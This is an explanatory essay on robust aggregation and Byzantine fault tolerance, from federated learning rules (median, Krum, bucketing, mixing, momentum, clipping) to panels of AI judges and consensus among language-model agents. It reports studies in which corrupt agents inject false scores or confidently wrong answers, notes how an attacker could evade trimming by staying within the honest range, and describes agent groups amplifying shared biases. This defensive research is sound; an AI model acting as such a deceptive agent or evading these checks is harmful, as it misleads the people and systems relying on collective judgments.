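They tested the theory on handwritten digit recognition, with ten honest workers who each held examples of only one digit. They added one to nine corrupt workers and tried the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and median, the geometric median and Krum, each combined with the neighbor mixing described below. With four or more corrupt workers, which is more than a quarter of the total, all four rules failed to converge. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. They could only estimate G and B roughly, so the experiment doesn't confirm the exact formula, but it does show that these rules can fail when well under half of the workers are corrupt.

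Another test used least-squares regression with 20 honest workers. The formula's upper bound was close to the measured error when few workers were corrupt. When more than a quarter were corrupt, the bound was higher than the loss before training began, so it gave no useful guarantee.

### When robust rules ignore minorities

Disagreement among advisors can distort the output of robust rules even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose six of eleven honest advisors report 110 and five report 90. The mean is about 100.9, but the median and Krum both return 110. If the same advisors report the same values in every round, the five in the minority never affect the result.

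Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, found this in training. They built a set of handwritten digits in which each class was half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes made up about 75% of the examples. They shuffled the examples, divided them among 16 honest workers, and had each worker compute its gradient from one example at a time. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, and most of the 16 gradients in any round came from the two common classes. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median therefore learned those two classes and ignored the other eight. Their accuracy stopped at 75%, a limit the trimmed mean did not have.

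In this case all workers drew from the same data, so larger batches would have solved the problem, but they don't help when each worker holds different classes. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained 20 honest workers on unequal classes of digits in both ways.

| Accuracy with no corrupt workers | Workers share the same mix of data | Workers hold different data |
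|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

### Averaging in small groups first

The remedy in the 2020 paper is bucketing, in which the server divides the reports at random into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. For the panel with six reports of 110 and five of 90, groups of two give five pairs and one single report. The median of these six values is 100 in about 87% of random groupings and 105 in the rest. Both are much closer to the panel's mean of about 101 than the median without bucketing, which is 110.

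Averaging s independent reports divides their variance by s, but it reduces tolerance to corruption, as it did with Minsker's groups. The fraction of corrupt groups can be up to s times the fraction of corrupt reports. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that groups of two can cut a breakdown point of one half to one quarter. With eleven advisors, three corrupt ones in three different groups control half of the six averages and break the median. Without grouping, breaking the median takes six corrupt advisors. Random grouping puts three corrupt advisors in different groups about 73% of the time.

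Bucketing is most useful when corruption is rare. A server that expects 5% corruption can average groups of nine before taking the geometric median, because at most 45% of the groups are then corrupt. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when the group size is chosen this way, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median is proportional to the corrupt fraction. These guarantees are averages over the random groupings, and an unlucky grouping can produce a much larger error.

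### Mixing each report with its neighbors

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random groups with a fixed procedure called nearest neighbor mixing. The server replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

Suppose that f = 3, the eight honest reports are the whole numbers from 98 to 105, and three corrupt advisors report 1,000. Mixing replaces each report with the mean of the eight reports closest to it, counting itself. For each honest report, those eight are the honest ones, so all eight become 101.5, the honest mean. The three false reports become 439.4. The median of the mixed reports is 101.5, compared with 103 for the original reports.

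Mixing helps most when few workers are corrupt. With 1% corruption, the smallest possible robustness coefficient is about 0.01, but Krum's is at least about 1 no matter how few workers are corrupt. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the coefficients of Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median to the order of f/n. These coefficients stay finite for any f below n/2, so unlike bucketing, mixing does not lower the fraction of corrupt workers that can be tolerated. If B is above zero, however, the constant factors in the coefficients keep the guaranteed limit below 1/(2 + B²).

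Mixing can also make the answer worse. If the three corrupt advisors report 106.5 instead of 1,000, their reports are among the neighbors of several honest ones, and mixing raises the median from 103 to 103.5. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves robustness when f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than 1/9. Here κ is the coefficient of the rule before mixing. With eleven advisors, the condition allows at most one corrupt advisor, and only if κ is above 4.

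Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) report in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* that both bucketing and mixing do much worse when a large share of workers is corrupt. Mixing also requires the distance between every pair of reports, which they consider too much computation for large systems.

Their alternative is to reduce the disagreement before the workers report. A worker's gradient is roughly an average of the gradients for each class of example, weighted by how common each class is in the worker's data. If all workers agree on a target mix, each can reweight its examples to match. For a target of half cats and half dogs, a worker with 90 cat pictures and 10 dog pictures would multiply each cat's weight by 0.56 and each dog's by 5. Reweighting corrects only for differences in how common the classes are. It can't help a worker who has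 no examples of a class, as in the experiment where each worker held examples of only one digit.

### Small errors over many rounds

The maximum bias describes one use of a rule, but training may use the rule thousands of times. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel. Over 1,000 rounds, random errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 3, while errors of that size that always point in the same direction add up to 100.

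As the parameters drift, the gradient changes to oppose the drift, so the damage depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is ½μx² and the rule's output is always too high by e. The server then uses μx + e instead of the true gradient μx, and training settles at x = −e/μ, where the loss is e²/(2μ) above its minimum. With e = 1 and μ = 1, x settles 1 away from its best value and the loss is 0.5 above its minimum. With μ = 0.01, those gaps grow to 100 and 50. If μ were 0, x would drift forever.

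Coordinated false reports that stayed within the spread of the honest ones have ruined training, even though the rules limited their effect in each round.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that every rule that uses only the current round's reports has this weakness. Reshuffling the workers' names in every round doesn't change such a rule's result. For any method with this property, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of εσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the noise in one worker's gradient. The proof requires at least 4(1 + ln t) corrupt workers for t rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it applies to large systems.

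A server that tracks each worker's reports across rounds can do better. An error of 0.5σ in one round is not unusual, but an honest worker's average error over 100 rounds is typically about 0.1σ, so a worker who is off by 0.5σ on average stands out. This works only if the same workers stay corrupt. If different workers can be corrupt in each round, the lower bound applies to all methods. The server also has to stop a corrupt worker from returning under a new name, for instance by registering everyone before training.

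### Momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues put this memory in the workers. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each honest worker sends a running average called its momentum,

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

where β is between 0 and 1. The server applies a robust rule to these averages. If the gradient changes slowly, β = 0.9 reduces an honest worker's noise from σ to about 0.23σ, and β = 0.99 reduces it to about 0.07σ. Since a robust rule's error is proportional to the spread of the honest reports, the bias shrinks with it. For a single parameter with normal errors and 20% corruption, the median's maximum bias falls from 0.32σ to about 0.07σ at β = 0.9.

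Old gradients belong to old parameters, so a long average works only if the parameters move slowly. The convergence theorem therefore raises β as it shortens the steps. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is, apart from constants and smaller terms, at most

σ · √((1/n + ε)/T).

If five of 25 workers are corrupt, 1/n + ε is 0.24, compared with 0.04 if all 25 are honest, so reaching the same bound takes about six times as many rounds.

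The theorem needs a rule whose squared error shrinks in proportion to ε, which Krum and the medians do not provide on their own. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centered clipping, which starts from the previous round's answer v and limits how far any report can pull it:

new answer = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

If v is 100 and τ is 5, a false report of 1,195 counts as 105 and moves the combined answer of eleven advisors by only 5/11. Their proof covers cases where up to 10% of advisors are corrupt, and its bound has a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce.

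Wang and colleagues later proved that centered clipping is equivalent to Huber's compromise rule and withstands any corrupt fraction below one half. They also found that clipping's bias grows with heterogeneity and compounds over rounds. They prefer the capped squared penalty described earlier. In an example with nine corrupt workers out of 19, clipping settled on a biased answer even when it started from the honest mean, while the capped penalty moved toward that mean. The capped penalty still gives full weight to a false report within the cap.

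Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on a set of small photographs with 25 workers, of which five were corrupt in most tests and eleven in one. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centered clipping gave the best results in almost all tests.

Momentum can't remove heterogeneity, however, because an honest worker with unusual data is off in the same direction in every round, just as a corrupt one may be. Ruan and colleagues quantify this. Apart from constants, the squared length of the gradient at which training stalls is

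- κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum, and
- κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum, provided that κB² is small enough.

They also prove lower bounds of the same order, so momentum removes the part of the error floor due to noise but none of the part due to heterogeneity. With 17 workers, four of them corrupt, the smallest possible κ is 4/9. At B² = 1, the floor is 0.8(σ² + G²) without momentum and 0.8G² with it, so if σ is three times G, momentum lowers the floor by a factor of ten. The lower bounds use an aggregation rule built to be as harmful as its κ allows, so a real rule with the same κ may do better.

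Their experiments on handwritten digits separated the two effects by first training with 17 workers, all honest. When the workers held very different data and used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging. When the workers held similar data and used one example at a time, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum made them about as good. The last test combined different data, single examples and four corrupt workers. Momentum lowered the error under all three attacks, but the error was still higher than when averaging only the honest workers.

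## Small panels and advisors that share a fault

The median of eleven reports withstands five corrupt advisors and breaks at six. Whether that is good enough depends on how often six or more advisors are corrupt at once, which the breakdown point does not measure. That frequency depends on how often each advisor fails, the size of the panel, and whether the advisors fail for the same reasons.

### The chance of a corrupt majority

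Suppose each advisor is corrupt with probability 30%, independently of the others. Two corrupt advisors break the median of a panel of three. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%, and the chance of three is 0.3³ = 2.7%, so the median breaks 21.6% of the time. In a panel of eleven, it takes six corrupt advisors to break the median, and the chance of six or more is 7.8%.

| Advisors | Corrupt advisors that break the median | Chance of that many if each is corrupt 10% of the time | 20% | 30% | 40% |
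|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 21.6% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 5.2% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 6 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 51 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | about 2% |

Adding a fourth advisor to a panel of three makes it less safe, because two corrupt advisors can still break the median and there is now one more advisor who might be corrupt.

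Rules with a lower breakdown point fail much more often. The trimmed mean of eleven reports with k = 2 breaks when three or more advisors are corrupt. If each advisor is corrupt 10% of the time, the trimmed mean breaks 9% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the median. If each is corrupt 30% of the time, the trimmed mean breaks 69% of the time.

### Faults with a common cause

These figures all assume independent faults. If a shared fault corrupts every advisor 30% of the time and none of them otherwise, a majority is corrupt 30% of the time, whatever the panel's size.

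Suppose the eleven advisors all use the same gauge, which reads 20 too low. Their reports run from 75 to 85 instead of from 95 to 105. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all translation equivariant, so each gives an answer 20 lower. The reports agree with one another as closely as before, so the collector could not detect the error from them.

Most panels probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a common cause corrupts the whole panel on 10% of occasions, and the rest of the time each advisor is corrupt independently with probability 22%. Each advisor is still corrupt about 30% of the time. The median breaks 21% of the time with three advisors, 12% with eleven and 10% with 101. Adding advisors reduces the risk from separate faults, but the 10% from the common cause remains.

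The median can break even more often than it does under a fault that corrupts every advisor at once. If exactly six of the eleven advisors are corrupt on 55% of occasions, and none on the rest, the average advisor is still corrupt 30% of the time, but the median breaks 55% of the time. Corrupt advisors who coordinate would choose this pattern, because six are enough to break the median and a seventh adds nothing.

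The collector may know where the advisors get their information even without knowing who is corrupt. Suppose eleven advisors rely on three sources, each wrong 10% of the time independently of the others. If five advisors use the first source and three use each of the others, the median can break only when at least two sources are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. If six use the first source, that source alone can break the median, and the risk rises to 10%. Moving one of those six to another source therefore cuts the risk by almost three quarters.

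### The effective size of a panel

Honest advisors can also share errors, and the usual way to measure the effect is the correlation γ between the errors of two advisors. If each of N reports has an error of variance σ², the variance of their mean is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)γσ²) / N² = σ² · (1 + (N − 1)γ)/N.

A panel of M independent advisors would have a variance of σ²/M. The two are equal when M is

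N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ),

which is the effective size of the panel. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/γ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation γ | 3 advisors | 11 advisors | 100 advisors | Ceiling, 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With γ = 0.3 and σ = 3, the mean of eleven reports has a standard error of 1.8, twice the 0.9 it would have if the advisors were independent. Increasing the panel from eleven advisors to a hundred lowers the standard error only to about 1.7.

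Several studies in 2026 measured these correlations in panels of language models that judge other models' output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly gave the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items, so they seem to share a tendency to overuse it.

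*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, so a unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Judges that differed only in the seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

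Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still did better than any single judge. By the formula, even an unlimited number of judges, all from different families, would be worth only about 1/0.34 = 2.9 independent ones.

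Effective size describes how precise an average is, but it does not give the chance of a corrupt majority. In the example with a common cause, corruption in any two advisors has a correlation of 0.26, so eleven advisors have an effective size of 3.1, and the median breaks 12% of the time. Suppose instead that each advisor is corrupt with probability 53% on half of all occasions and 7% on the other half. The overall rate of 30%, the correlation and the effective size are the same, but the median breaks 29% of the time. On a very large panel, it breaks 10% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. To find the chance of breakdown, a collector has to know how often many advisors are corrupt at once, which the correlations between pairs do not determine.

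### Three AI judges with injected errors

Acharya and colleagues, whose panels of AI judges came up in the opening section, tested robust rules on very small panels. Their preprint from Amazon Web Services, which they describe as under review, compares the mean with the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median.

They used 13 language models with published weights as judges, ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and formed four panels of three from the smaller models. The judges scored texts from three collections. In HelpSteer 2, trained people had rated 1,000 texts from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. HelpSteer 3 records which of two answers people preferred. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 provided the reference scores on four qualities, so accuracy there means agreement with another language model.

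The test then replaced individual scores with false ones. For each text, each judge's scores had the same chance of replacement, from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. There were four kinds of false score:

- zeros for every quality, as for an unreadable reply;
- inverted scores, so that a true 3 on the scale from 0 to 4 becomes a 1;
- random extremes, where each quality independently gets the lowest or highest score;
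- remote scores, which add 10 and a heavy-tailed random number to the truth and usually lie far outside the scale.

With three judges, the geometric median withstands one false report. At a replacement rate of 30%, two or more of the three reports are false for 21.6% of texts, so every result at that rate includes many texts with more false reports than the rule can withstand.

The largest differences came from remote scores. At 40% on HelpSteer 2, one panel's mean had a root-mean-square error of about 4,951, roughly 540 times the geometric median's error of about 9.2. Both estimates are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, where always answering 2 would never be off by more than 2 on any quality.

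The paper's theorem that the mean has "unbounded bias" also holds only if scores can fall outside the scale. If the software limited every score to between 0 and 4, a 30% corruption rate could shift the average by at most 1.2 points. The judges hardly ever left the scale, and their scores on HelpSteer 2 ranged from −1 to 4.

Random extremes stay on the scale and are a fairer test. With 30% corruption on HelpSteer 2, a panel of three judges totaling 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% lower than its error of about 1.45 with the mean. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median here. The paper also stresses that the same panel beat a single judge with 675 billion parameters, which had an error of 1.55. But false scores also replaced 30% of the single judge's answers, and there were no other judges to outvote them.

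With zeros and inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median stayed within 0.3 of each other. A difference of 0.3 would be about as large as the 0.27 gain under random extremes, so the choice of rule could matter here too. The paper says that such faults can leave the mean unchanged when the false score falls in the middle of the scale, but this doesn't explain the result for zeros, which are at the end of the scale.

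A simpler explanation is that the false scores agree with one another. Suppose the honest judges all give the true scores and the false scores are a distance D away. If one judge of three is false, the geometric median is exactly right and the mean is off by D/3. If two are false, the geometric median is off by the full D and the mean by only 2D/3. Let r be the replacement rate. The mean's expected squared error is lower when

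3r(1 − r)² · (1/9) + 3r²(1 − r) · (4/9) < 3r²(1 − r),

which simplifies to r > 1/6. At 30%, the root-mean-square error is 0.40D for the mean and 0.46D for the geometric median. At 10%, it is 0.20D for the mean and 0.17D for the geometric median. With eleven judges, the geometric median wins even at 30%, by 0.28D to 0.33D, because a corrupt majority is much rarer.

The mean also did slightly better when the injected scores were unbiased, meaning the truth plus random noise. All the rules became more accurate as these scores replaced more of the judges' own, so the judges' errors must have been larger than the injected noise. With no injected scores, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher.

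The case for the geometric median therefore depends on which faults occur and how often. The study counted only one natural fault, unreadable replies. Their average rates, given in the opening section, are far below most of the injected fault rates, and UltraFeedback had no unreadable replies. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test against naturally occurring failures.

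### Judges who are wrong together

Acharya and colleagues replaced scores independently for each judge, so their test leaves out shared faults. They did measure the average correlation between two judges' scores, which was 0.49 on both HelpSteer collections and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Using these values for γ in the ceiling 1/γ, they concluded that no panel drawn from these judges could be worth more than about 2.0 independent judges on HelpSteer, or 1.4 on UltraFeedback.

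But the formula for effective size needs the correlation between errors, and these are correlations between scores. Two excellent judges with independent errors would still give similar scores, because both recognize good texts. The ceilings of 2.0 and 1.4 are therefore probably too low.

A second measurement is closer to the quantity in the formula. For each text, it records whether each judge's scores were within a chosen distance of the reference scores. The correlation between one judge being close and another being close was 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the collection and the distance. Three judges were therefore equivalent to between 1.45 and 1.58 independent ones. However, if a reference score is wrong, every accurate judge is far from it at the same time, so the judges appear to share an error that is actually in the reference.

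The correlation weakens the study's guarantee for the geometric median. The guarantee uses Minsker's lemma, so it needs most of the judges to be near the truth. For correlated judges, Acharya and colleagues prove that it holds with probability at least

1 − 1/(β² · N_eff),

where β is a safety margin that must be below one half. With N_eff = 1.5, this number is negative for every allowed β, so the formula guarantees nothing. The paper admits this but suggests that it would be informative for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2. That appears to be a mistake, since β = 0.2 requires an effective size above 25, and a correlation of 0.2 limits it to 5.

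The study also found that errors fell sharply between one judge and three and then leveled off at four, which it attributes to correlation. Another reason, when scores are corrupt, is that four judges, like three, withstand only one false report. The study tested at most four judges, so it doesn't show whether five or eleven would have done better.

Some judges also had consistent biases. On UltraFeedback, three of Anthropic's Claude models, which the study used only for comparison, gave lower scores than the reference on every quality, while several small models gave higher scores by similar amounts. A panel of only Claude models would therefore have given low scores under any aggregation rule. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether the Claude models were too strict or GPT-4 was too generous.

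### When advisors must agree among themselves

Sometimes there is no trusted collector, and the advisors must settle on one answer by sending messages to one another. They then face the problem of the Byzantine generals from the opening section, and fewer than one third of them may be corrupt. For n advisors, f of them corrupt, the condition is

n ≥ 3f + 1.

The threshold n > 3f comes from a counting argument. Suppose each advisor accepts a value once n − f advisors support it. They can't require more, because the f corrupt advisors might stay silent. Two groups can accept different values only if those values receive at least 2(n − f) declarations of support in total. Each of the n − f honest advisors supports one value, and each of the f corrupt ones can support both by telling different colleagues different things, so there are at most n + f declarations. A split is therefore impossible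 if 2(n − f) > n + f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

With eleven advisors, three of them corrupt, a value needs eight supporters to be accepted. Two different values can't both be accepted, because that would take 16 declarations. The eight honest advisors make one each and the three corrupt ones at most two each, which gives only 14. With four corrupt, a value needs seven supporters. If four of the seven honest advisors favor 98 and three favor 102, the corrupt ones can tell the first group 98 and the second 102. The first group then counts eight supporters for 98 and the second counts seven for 102, so the two groups accept different values.

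If every message reached everyone in the same form, a corrupt advisor could support only one value. There would then be at most n declarations, and the condition would be 2(n − f) > n, or n > 2f, meaning that a majority of the advisors would have to be honest. This is the condition that applies with a trusted collector.

The counting argument covers one method of reaching agreement, but Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that no method works for three generals if one is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare what they received. The first lieutenant receives "attack", but the second reports receiving "retreat". If the second is lying, the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, the first lieutenant sees the same messages and therefore attacks. The second, by the same reasoning,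 retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants has three versions of the order and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have at least two true copies. If the commander lies, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. The proof for larger numbers has each of three generals simulate f generals. A method that worked for 3f generals with f traitors would then also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

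Anand and Pappas (2026) list further requirements in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages. If some advisors can't contact each other directly, the network must also stay connected when any 2f advisors are removed.

### Language models that try to agree

The threshold means that a method exists, but a group of advisors won't necessarily find one on its own. Recent tests of language models show how far a group can fall short of what is possible.

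Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each started with a random number, and in each round it proposed a value, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A game succeeded if at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and the honest agents then all held the same value, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

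With no corrupt agents, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. The larger model's success rate was 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present and 75.4% when they didn't.

The second test combined eight honest copies of the larger model with one to four corrupt ones. Three corrupt agents out of eleven are within the threshold, and four out of twelve are just outside it. Berdoz and colleagues report that even one corrupt agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed games ran out of time, and the corrupt agents rarely got the group to accept a wrong value.

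Each corrupt agent had to send the same message to everyone, so all honest agents saw the same list of proposals and did not really face the generals' problem. They lacked a fixed rule that all of them applied. If they had agreed beforehand to take the lowest first-round proposal, every group without corrupt agents would have succeeded immediately.

Anand and Pappas tested agents given part of such a rule. Fifteen honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while a varying number of corrupt agents pushed toward the two ends of the range. The threshold allows seven corrupt agents in this setup, but with six, none of 30 games ended in agreement, even when the agents had 30 rounds instead of 10.

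They then sorted the proposals in each round and removed the f lowest and f highest before the honest agents saw the rest. This is the first step of the trimmed mean, so the remaining proposals stay within the honest range. Agreement rose to about 100%. In another test, they kept f at 6 while the true number of corrupt agents was 0, 2 or 4.

| Games that ended in agreement | No corrupt agents | 2 corrupt | 4 corrupt |
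|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals shown | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Six lowest and six highest removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, and the results without trimming varied a lot between tests. The corrupt agents had no information about the trimming and kept proposing extreme values, which trimming removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer opponent could evade trimming by keeping its proposals within the range of the honest ones.

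The models in both studies were small, and size makes a large difference when no agent is corrupt. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues measured how large a group of agents can get before it stops reaching a common choice. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached a common choice with 1,000, the largest group tested. A press release on the same study, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, adds that all ten models tended to follow the majority, though less strongly in larger groups.

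Evidence on stronger models that face corrupt agents is scarcer and mixed. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* found that agents based on language models were more skeptical of false messages than traditional software agents and did better in every kind of network tested. It also proposed a protocol that weights each answer by the agent's confidence in it.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested that protocol with an agent that gives wrong answers and claims to be completely certain. Four copies of GPT-5, two of the weaker GPT-4o and the corrupt agent answered 30 commonsense questions. One corrupt agent out of seven is well within the threshold. When every agent could communicate with every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% before they exchanged answers to 14% afterward. The accuracy of the GPT-5 agents alone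 fell from 85% to 17%.

In the protocol that Lee and colleagues propose instead, each agent scores the other agents' answers. It then discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the exchange. The protocol works only for questions whose answers an agent can check, at least roughly, so it can't help agents agree on an arbitrary number. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the results may not hold for the newest models.

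Advisors can come to share a fault by talking to one another, even if none of them is corrupt. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones and even reverse the models' preferences, and that these effects change unpredictably with group size. A collector who wants eleven separate opinions should therefore gather the reports before the advisors see one another's answers.
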